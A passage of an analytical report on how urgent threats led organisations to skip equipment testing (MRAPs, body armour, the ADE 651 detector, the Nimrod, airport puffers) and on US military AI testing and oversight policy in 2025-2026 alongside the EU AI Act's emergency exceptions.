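Officials may also waive normal requirements. Some waivers have little to do with safety, as when the Army secretary lifted a restriction on which countries could supply armour steel. Others remove a test, such as the one on a contractor's first armour plates, which the Army can waive if the contractor has already supplied the same approved product. An urgent purchase can therefore mean later testing, less testing or both.

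### Mine-resistant vehicles

Insurgents' homemade bombs, mostly hidden along roads, caused about 75% of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2008. Marine commanders had asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps first offered them its standard light vehicles, Humvees, with added armour. Commanders kept asking for more protection, and in February 2007 the Navy approved production of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below.

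The Navy official who approved production told the programme to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step, so it ran the steps at the same time. The Marine Corps gave contracts to nine manufacturers and ordered four vehicles from each for blast and driving tests. It soon dropped one manufacturer that could not deliver in time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. Later orders depended partly on results in progressively harder tests.

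The department ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began in late 2007. By May 2008 manufacturers had delivered 9,121, although one manufacturer's vehicles had not finished those tests.

Most vehicles passed the first blast tests, but driving tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. GAO warned that the department might have to refit thousands of trucks it had already received. The department also bought 110 vehicles from two manufacturers but never sent them to the troops, because early tests found too many faults. At $600,000 each, the price given in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they would have cost about $66 million, or 0.3% of the $22 billion Congress had provided by then.

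GAO later judged the approach successful, according to DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*. The programme had used only proven technology and set few requirements. It had also tested crew protection first, because poor steering would matter less than failing to stop a blast. A company in a hurry could likewise start by testing whether a security tool stops attacks and whether it can shut down anything vital.

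Testing caused little of the delay. Two years passed between the commanders' request and the approval of production, while the first phase of tests took about four months. If the vehicles saved as many lives as the Pentagon believes, the slow decision led to far more deaths than a slightly longer test would have.

### How many lives the vehicles saved

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees (Breaking Defense, 2012). He probably meant that their risk of death was 14 times lower, because the literal claim would require that at most one in 14 people survived an explosion in a Humvee. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives a smaller difference for deaths and injuries together, with a casualty rate of 6% in MRAPs and 22% in armoured Humvees.

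The Pentagon once estimated that MRAP trucks had saved up to 40,000 lives, but a year later it estimated just over 2,000 for Afghanistan, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. About 7,000 American troops died in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the higher figure would mean that the trucks prevented nearly six times as many deaths as occurred.

Two economists doubt that the trucks saved many lives. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) used restricted military data to study what happened when the Army replaced light vehicles with medium-armoured ones, and later replaced those with heavy ones such as MRAPs. In infantry units, medium vehicles cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, their threshold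 for good value. In administrative and support units, medium vehicles did not reduce deaths.

In an earlier essay, Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated that every seven medium vehicles saved one life among infantry, Inside Defense reported. The heavy vehicles cost about three times as much as the medium ones but saved no more lives.

The MRAP programme office sharply criticised the data. A published critique added that the analysis had not considered what killed the soldiers or compared how well the vehicles survived attacks. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured a unit's total casualties rather than its casualties per attack, and that their estimates changed little when they varied the statistical controls.

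Both sides could be partly right, because a truck can protect its crew much better in each explosion without reducing the unit's losses. Commanders may send better-protected crews down more dangerous roads, and insurgents may build bigger bombs, as they did when the Humvees got more armour. But if the casualty rates of 6% and 22% are per attack, the number of people caught in attacks would have to rise nearly fourfold to cancel the benefit. Such a large rise seems unlikely, so changes in behaviour probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

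If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, troops with medium armour lost little by waiting for MRAPs and the department could have tested for longer, but if the Pentagon is right, each month of delay killed people. Even by Rohlfs and Sullivan's figures, leaving troops in light vehicles would have led to many more deaths. They estimate that every seven medium vehicles saved one life, so never sending 700 of them to the infantry would have meant about 100 more deaths.

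The department could have settled much of this dispute while it was delivering the MRAPs. Factories needed well over a year to build them, so some units had to wait. The department could have used a lottery to decide which units in equally dangerous areas got MRAPs first, then compared their casualties. It bought 27,000 MRAPs for $45 billion without doing this, so researchers had to reconstruct the effect from records, as doctors did with convalescent plasma.

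### US body armour

American soldiers wear ceramic plates in their vests to stop rifle bullets. Before full production, each design has to pass a first article test, in which a laboratory straps sample plates to a block of clay and shoots at them. The clay stands in for the soldier's body, and the depth of the dent indicates how badly the blow would hurt. Later tests check samples from each batch.

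The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Ballistic Testing for Interceptor Body Armor Inserts Needs Improvement* (2011) examines seven Army contracts from 2004 to 2006, for 5.1 million plates worth $2.5 billion. Every first article test should have included some plates exposed to moisture and strong light, and others exposed to low air pressure. The Army office in charge left these plates out of 43 of the 44 tests that auditors reviewed.

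A director in that office told the auditors that the weathering and altitude tests took about a week, and that the office had replaced them with shots at plates in normal condition to meet an urgent wartime need. This is unusually direct evidence that a threat led an organisation to test less. The director also said that solid ceramic plates were not sensitive to moisture or pressure, but the office gave the auditors no evidence for this.

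The Army could have saved the same week by shipping the first plates of each design while the weathering tests ran, and recalling them if the design failed. It would also have learned whether moisture weakened plates that soldiers might wear for years.

Many of the other faults had little to do with haste:

- In 33 of 34 tests of front and back plates, laboratories used at least one plate of the wrong size. An engineer argued that size made no difference, but a specialist in the Pentagon's testing office said that recent tests had found deeper dents behind some large plates.
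- Of 1,266 tests of designs and batches, 655 took place at a temperature or humidity outside the permitted range.
- One laboratory subtracted 6 feet per second from a bullet's measured speed when it should have subtracted 7. The mistake made a valid shot look slightly too fast, so the laboratory discarded the result and tested another plate. With the original shot, the design would have failed. The Army accepted 33,696 plates of that design, at a cost of $24 million.

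One scientist oversaw at least 28 armour contracts and scored at least 13,202 ballistic tests, which may explain why nobody caught such mistakes. The war added to the workload, which may have weakened the checks even if nobody chose to skip any.

Nobody knows whether the plates protected soldiers less well as a result. The inspector general did no ballistic tests of its own and drew no conclusion about performance. An Army spokesman called the problem an issue of testing procedures rather than safety, according to International Business Times' *Army Says Improperly Tested $2.5 Billion Body Armor Safe*. Officials also said that the plates could stop more powerful bullets than the enemy was using. That is a reasonable argument that the plates had a safety margin, but because the size of the margin is unknown, it doesn't show that any particular test was unnecessary.

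An earlier audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Testing Requirements for Body Armor* (2009), was harsher. The auditors concluded that three of eight designs that had passed under one contract should have failed, and they asked the Army to take back 16,413 sets of plates. The Army and the Pentagon's testing office disagreed, but the Army secretary agreed to collect the plates until the deputy defence secretary settled the question.

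Auditors also looked for first article tests across 28 contracts and did not find them for 13, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). The inspector general described this as missing documentation, and such tests were run under many of these contracts. Without records, the Army could not show afterwards which risks it had accepted. By January 2014 the department had standardised first article testing across all its branches, according to the title of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Followup Audit* (2014).

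### A bomb detector that detected nothing

The ADE 651, a hand-held bomb detector that a British company sold to Iraq, never worked. It consisted of a plastic grip and a swivelling metal wand, with no battery. According to *The bomb detector that bombed* in Maclean's, the device was supposedly charged by the user's body and contained a piece of paper matched to the "ionic charge" of explosives. The seller, James McCormick, had adapted it from a novelty golf-ball finder.

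Iraqi security forces used the bomb detector at hundreds of checkpoints while bombs were killing people in the streets. Accounts of the purchase vary. Maclean's reports that Iraq bought 2,000 devices for $85 million, or $42,500 each, which is within the range of $16,500 to $60,000 given in The Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless*. *The Little Bomb-Detecting Device That Couldn't* cites BusinessWeek's estimate of more than 6,000 devices for at least $38 million.

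Such a device can seem to work because the wand moves when the user's hand tilts slightly. A user who suspects a car, or knows where the explosives are, tends to tilt their hand that way unintentionally, so a sales demonstration can look convincing. At a checkpoint, a user who waves a car through rarely learns whether it carried a bomb.

A test lasting one afternoon would have shown that the ADE 651 bomb detector didn't work. A tester hides explosives in one of two identical boxes, out of the user's sight, and the user tries to pick the right box with the detector. They repeat this ten times. A working detector should find the explosives nearly every time, while a useless one has about a one in 1,000 chance of being right all ten times. The ADE 651 did no better than chance when Sandia National Laboratories in the US tested it, according to Sandboxx's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of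 the worst cases*. Israeli testers reached a similar result in 2008.

But haste does not explain why Iraq kept the device. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2010) reports that much of the money apparently went back to the Iraqi officials who had approved the sale. According to the blog Musings on Iraq (2010), American officers repeatedly warned the Interior Ministry, which cleared itself in a report and blocked its own inspector general from investigating. The inspector general estimated that hundreds of people had died because of the device. *Iraq Counts on Magic Wands to Stop ISIS* (Siegel, 2015) reports that police and soldiers in Baghdad were still carrying it in 2015, two years after a British court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison.

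The threat probably made the device easier to sell and corruption made it harder to remove. A quick test protects a buyer only if someone who doesn't profit from the sale can act on the result.

### The Nimrod and a temporary fix that stayed

On 13 April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain's Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could equip the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, to refuel in flight. The South Atlantic was too far away for it otherwise. Nimrods had never had refuelling equipment, writes Brice (2022), a volunteer at the Royal Air Force Museum. A converted Nimrod flew on 27 April and connected to a tanker aircraft the next day. Engineers cleared the system on 30 April, 17 days after the ministry's question, according to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982*.

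The war ended in June, but the Nimrods kept the ability to refuel in flight. In about 1989 the manufacturer, British Aerospace, installed a permanent refuelling system. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the official inquiry, led by the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Three design flaws contributed, one in each of three systems the manufacturers installed: part of the duct system in about 1969, another part in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

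Haddon-Cave listed the permanent system of 1989 among the flaws, rather than the wartime one, so the 17-day rush in 1982 does not explain the fire by itself. Engineers had seven years to examine the arrangement properly before making it permanent. In the mid-1980s, flight tests of another version of the Nimrod revealed the risk of fuel reaching the hot pipe, but the air force changed nothing on the patrol aircraft, FlightGlobal reported.

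An emergency measure can become permanent because it seems to work. Each safe flight makes a new review look less necessary, even though fuel may not leak near a hot duct for thousands of flights. CrowdStrike similarly gained confidence from the success of earlier rules, none of which had used the faulty input. A company that lets an AI tool disconnect servers during an attack could easily leave that permission in place for years.

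The inquiry also found serious faults unrelated to the Falklands. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, and the ministry drew up a safety case, a document meant to identify every hazard that could destroy the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the ministry's team then rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Everyone involved tended to assume that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in 2004 should have alerted them.

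Financial pressure also mattered. According to Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, the ministry's support organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 report had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. XV230 would probably have been retired by 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time. These pressures existed in peacetime, so an organisation that blames an enemy for all its missing checks may overlook those it lost because of budget cuts.

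The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent authority to judge whether military aircraft are safe to fly (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009).

### Airport "puffers"

Civilian agencies have also rushed to buy protection. In 2004 suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, responded by installing explosives trace portals, known as puffers. The machine blows puffs of air at a passenger standing inside and analyses the loosened particles for explosives.

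Between July 2005 and June 2006, the agency put 101 puffers into 36 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable, and that the agency never ran an operational test of the models it installed. The agency also checked only some of the 157 requirements and later could not tell GAO which ones. In limited field trials, manufacturers had supplied machines set up differently from the ones that had passed laboratory tests.

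Officials told GAO that they went ahead anyway to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers. This explanation, like the Army's for the missing armour tests, directly links a threat to reduced testing. But at least six months passed between the Russian bombings and the first installation, which was probably enough time to trial the final models.

In airports, dirt and humidity helped break the machines. The General Electric model averaged 559 hours between critical failures, far short of the required 1,460. The agency had tried puffers in several airports for several months beforehand but had collected too little data to notice. Running 20 machines, about a tenth of the 207 the agency bought, for 16 hours a day over 30 days would have revealed the problem. They would have logged 9,600 hours and failed about 17 times, compared with fewer than seven at the required rate.

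Repairs were fairly quick, and the General Electric machines were available 98.05% of the time, close to the required 98.38%. But their upkeep cost more than expected, and the agency could not say whether they worked better than existing searches. It stopped installing them in June 2006, and by September 2009 only 22 remained in airports. The clearest harm was wasted money and effort, and GAO does not report that a puffer missed a bomb.

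After the puffers, the agency again installed machines early. In 2009 GAO found that it had replaced existing checks with full-body scanners at some checkpoints before finishing operational tests of the scanners. If a new machine misses something the old search would have caught, installing it early makes passengers less safe.

### What the purchases have in common

| Purchase | Testing before use | Role of the threat | What followed |
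|---|---|---|---|
| MRAPs | Blast tests first, operational tests during deliveries | Reason for overlapping the steps | Good crew protection, but faults in every make |
| Armour plates | Weathering and altitude tests missing in 43 of 44 cases | Officials' stated reason | Effect on protection unknown |
| ADE 651 | No sound test by the buyer on record | Helped the seller, alongside alleged bribes | Useless detectors at checkpoints for years |
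| Nimrod refuelling | 17 days from request to clearance | Reason for the 1982 version only | Fire that killed 14 in 2006 |
| Puffers | No operational test of the final models | Officials' stated reason | Frequent breakdowns and withdrawal |

The armour plates and the puffers support the claim that a threat can make organisations test less. The evidence that skipping tests did harm is good for the puffers, because an operational test would have revealed the breakdowns. It is weaker for the armour, because nobody has traced a soldier's injury to the missing tests. These cases are unlikely to be typical, because members of Congress asked for both audits, and few people investigate an urgent purchase that goes well.

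How much testing a buyer should do before using equipment depends on what the buyer doesn't yet know. Nobody knew whether the ADE 651 bomb detector worked at all, and an afternoon of testing would have answered that. Armoured trucks were a proven technology, so blast tests of a few vehicles were enough to justify the first large orders. Months of further testing before any delivery would have left troops in weaker vehicles. A short trial was unlikely to reproduce the Nimrod fire. Engineers had to study where spilled fuel could go, and they could have done so while the aircraft kept flying without refuelling in mid-air.

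Most of the missing tests would have taken little time compared with the rest of the purchase. The armour tests would have taken a week, in contracts that ran for years. A puffer trial would have taken about a month, and officials had at least six. Commanders who wanted MRAPs waited two years for a decision. A buyer who needs protection sooner may therefore save more time by deciding faster than by testing less.

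## US military AI testing since 2025

The Pentagon has made the clearest written case for putting speed ahead of testing. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He seems to accept that some models will go into use before anyone has made sure they behave as intended.

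### The argument for speed

Hegseth treats military AI as a race that the side that learns fastest will win. He writes that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a force that uses last year's model gives up some reliability and capability. He therefore wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also wants the department to learn more from field use. Troops would try a tool and report problems within days, and developers would send updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

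This argument supports testing later more than testing less, and parts of it are sound. Test results go out of date when an enemy adapts, and keeping an old model may be less safe than switching to a new one that makes fewer mistakes. But field trials reveal a fault only if somebody notices it. An officer can see when a model has drafted a bad letter, but one who approves a strike that kills or injures people in a building the model misidentified may never learn of the mistake.

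In terms of the earlier formula, Hegseth also claims that, for every use of AI, a day of delay does more harm than a day of testing prevents. That may well be true of an office assistant, whose failures usually do little harm, but it is much less likely to be true of a tool that helps choose targets. He doesn't estimate the harm from delay or the harm that testing prevents, and he sets the same 30-day goal for both tools.

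### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers", in a passage that lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. Hegseth could mean obstacles that hold up testing, such as missing data, or the tests themselves. The second reading seems more likely, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

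To remove these barriers, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules. The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires, such as those for major weapons. But it could probably waive the department's special review of autonomous weapons, because that requirement comes from the department's own directive.

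In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the Pentagon's approach to testing but think the removal of many barriers was long overdue. They distinguish security accreditation, which assesses whether a program would endanger the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which tests whether the program does what the vendor claims. Accreditation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the vendor has often replaced the model. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up accreditation and keep capability evaluation as a separate, independent requirement.

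To speed up accreditation, the Army launched Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 and plans to connect it to advanced AI models to make security tests faster (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

Thirty days could also be enough for a capability evaluation if the department prepared it in advance. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven, a system that finds objects in military images, identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. A test with about 70 objects each for the system and the analysts would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Detecting a gap between 80% and 84% would take about 1,900 objects each, and one analyst could label that many in 32 hours at a minute per object. The department could then reuse the test for every new model, as long as the images stayed secret and covered enough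 kinds of terrain and weather.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent system for repeating them. With no test ready, officials have little choice but to trust the vendor or miss the 30-day deadline.

### Winning a race and stopping an attack

Most of Hegseth's reasons for haste have little to do with defence against AI-enabled attackers. He describes military AI as a race or an arms race five times. Only two of the strategy's seven priority projects clearly involve an enemy's AI. One develops ways of fighting with and against AI, and the other improves simulations so that the US stays ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries".

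The strategy is good evidence that rivalry can put pressure on testing, as the race models predict for armed forces, but weak evidence that attackers do. The US would have the same reason to hurry if nobody had ever attacked it with AI, because a country that leads a race and waits a month loses part of its lead. That loss may or may not matter later, whereas a defender who waits suffers the attacks that a new tool would have stopped.

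A newer order on drones is a better example of defensive pressure. On 5 November 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Unauthorised drones had been flying over US bases more often, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would no longer delay protection against them.

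The order gives officials a reason to approve requests, because a refusal is recorded as a risk. Vincent mentions no requirement to record the risks of an approval. However, the order covers approvals in general and still provides for legal reviews. Vincent doesn't report that it removes any tests, and the drones may not use AI.

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries, running largely automatically, mistook a British and an American aircraft over Iraq for threats and shot them down, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades, as Kane and Chaudhry note, so the number of tests was probably not the main problem. Its operators had learned to trust the system and could not question its sensor data.

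### Cuts to the weapons-testing office

The Pentagon began reducing its capacity to oversee tests before it published the AI strategy. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. The armed services run most of these tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

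On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what followed. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although 20 of the original posts had been vacant. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised posts. The cyber assessment programme had regained nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare team had only five of its 19.

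The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after ranging between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. GAO found that some programmes had finished their tests, some had merged, others had ended, and some no longer needed oversight in the office's judgment. GAO doesn't say how many programmes left for each reason, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of scrutiny by an unknown amount. Not every programme that left had finished its tests. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, gives operational testing of the Army's new rifle as an example of what the office dropped.

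The office lost proportionally more staff than programmes, so even after its partial recovery it had nearly four programmes per authorised post, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on a support contract.

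As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track pathway, Military Times (2026) reports. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. The office's staff worry that the armed services could use the pathway to avoid legally required tests. The count shows a gap in oversight, but there is no comparable count from before the cuts to show whether the gap has grown.

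To justify the cuts, Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work and estimated savings of $300 million a year. In a speech in November 2025 he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was apparently willing to buy more weapons that worked poorly if troops got the good ones sooner.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the US defence department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. But GAO suggests requiring mature technology, which also helped the MRAP armoured vehicle programme succeed. In a separate review in December 2025, GAO found that the department's rules for software and urgent purchases included some good testing practices, while its rules for major weapons and the fast-track pathway mostly lacked them. GAO considers it good practice to involve testers early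 and test repeatedly, which can prevent late and expensive repairs.

AI-enabled attackers are not among the official reasons for the cuts. An organisation can lose checks through cost-cutting even when no enemy is involved, as happened with the Nimrod.

### The missing test reports

By 31 July 2026, all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in a letter published on 12 August (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The office must by law give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and the lawmakers argue that Congress always intended the public to have access too. They also asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

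Removing a report makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the Pentagon now tests less, though it does not cancel any tests. Outsiders have the most reason to ask now, given the Pentagon's stated policy. Congress ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

### The office for responsible AI

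A separate part of the Pentagon works on making its AI safe and trustworthy, which the department calls Responsible AI. This work is partly meant to speed up adoption, because people use a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that the work lacked staff and coordination. The responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

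The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they ran into problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, but the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write one and to address the staff shortage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

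The gap in meetings began before Hegseth took office in January 2025, so the AI strategy did not cause it. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Their explanation is plausible, and it means oversight can weaken simply because new technology keeps the same few people busy.

The shortage matters more as the department uses more AI. The department reported 378 uses as of February 2026, or 126 for each filled post, although its individual components do most of the checking. GAO asked ten components about one use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These answers suggest that local checks do not reliably make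 up for the shortage, though ten selected cases cannot represent all 378.

### A presidential order for both speed and assurance

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies have to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and provide the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, they have to test AI rigorously and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

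By these definitions, a reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also keeps working outside the conditions its designers intended. A steerable system lets people shape its behaviour towards their goals, and a controllable one lets them monitor and correct it. A test on vendor benchmarks could cover at most part of this demanding standard.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz take the memo's promise of assurance fairly seriously. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. He expects agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off. But he adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants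 Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who has studied public attitudes to autonomous weapons, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy. His main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memo.

Kane and Chaudhry are more critical, arguing that the order named no office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it, so deployment would far outpace independent testing. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the order's text largely supports their point. It gives the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to write a strategy for managing AI risks and to submit standard test methods, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It does not specify who will independently test each new model.

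Kane and Chaudhry overstate the order when they write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. That goal comes from Hegseth's January strategy. This leaves some room to reconcile the two documents, since "without delay" could allow for a short test and a necessary check would not be an unnecessary barrier.

The disagreement is mostly about what to expect from officials. Nguyen describes how the system should work, while Kane and Chaudhry look at the offices that would have to run it, and GAO's staffing figures support their pessimism. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon had still not set up three bodies Congress had authorised, including a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, after the deadlines had passed. The strategy's priority projects also missed their July deadline for first demonstrations. A lack of engineers and computing power may have delayed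 both the checks and the fast deployments.

### Rules still in progress

Trump's order also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. No revised version appears to be public. An update could clarify the rules rather than loosen them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updated definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a weapon falls outside the definition, its makers could avoid the special review without a waiver.

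In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill became law, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review. The bill would also set criteria for testing and make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

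That would give the office more work just as the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting its funding by two thirds. The previous year's defence law required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Washington Sun reported that the new bill had not become law by early December, when Congress was still considering what to add to it.

### The search for a waived test that did harm

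The Barrier Removal Board does not appear to have published any test waivers. It may have granted some in secret, or spent its time on contracts and data sharing. Good evidence shows that the Pentagon's leaders want fewer delays and that its test office can oversee less than it used to. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on body armour, where auditors counted the missing tests and an official explained why the Army had left them out.

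Nobody has publicly traced a failure to the new policy either. GAO warned of a risk but did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the test office would have caught. During the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far suggests that the cause was outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error.

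They also argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct. If so, the lack of known AI errors is weak evidence that the system worked well. Analysts could still estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the 1,000 targets against later images and ground reports. If one target in ten was wrong, a sample of 200 would measure the rate to within about four percentage points.

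The Senate bill would help with future cases by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Hegseth's order on drones already requires officials to record delays. If they also recorded the harm each delay caused, and the repository covered the same weapons, the Pentagon could compare the harm from deploying too early with the harm from waiting.

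## Policies that keep testing standards in an emergency

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive tests without telling the public. Other rule-makers have written exceptions that expire or that the public can count, and software companies have changed how they release updates. The evidence comes mostly from other fields, and nobody seems to have compared organisations that adopted defensive AI under such policies with organisations that adopted it without them.

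### Legal exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale or into use. *Article 46* allows temporary use while that assessment is still under way. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can authorise a specific system for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life or the protection of key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the same standard applies even though the formal assessment is unfinished.

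In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may switch a system on before getting permission, as long as they request it during or soon after use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This works for a list of suspects, but not for a server shutdown, because its effects can't be discarded.

The authority has to tell the European Commission and the other EU countries about each authorisation. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. The 15-day wait does not delay defenders, because they can run the system in the meantime.

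Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but there is nothing for it to suspend yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the regulation are missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, not attackers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

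Most defensive AI will never need Article 46, because the EU AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for it. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of an excluded decoy system that identifies and neutralises attacks in real time. Under the draft guidelines, a safety component directly protects against physical harm, as a fire alarm controller in a data centre does.

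The classification is less clear for a tool that can disconnect the machines that run a power grid. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page puts a grid's cybersecurity monitor outside the high-risk category, but that monitor only alerts staff and runs separately from the grid's controls. The 2026 amendments also count a component as a safety component if its failure endangers health and safety. A regulator could therefore treat a tool that shuts down grid controls as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

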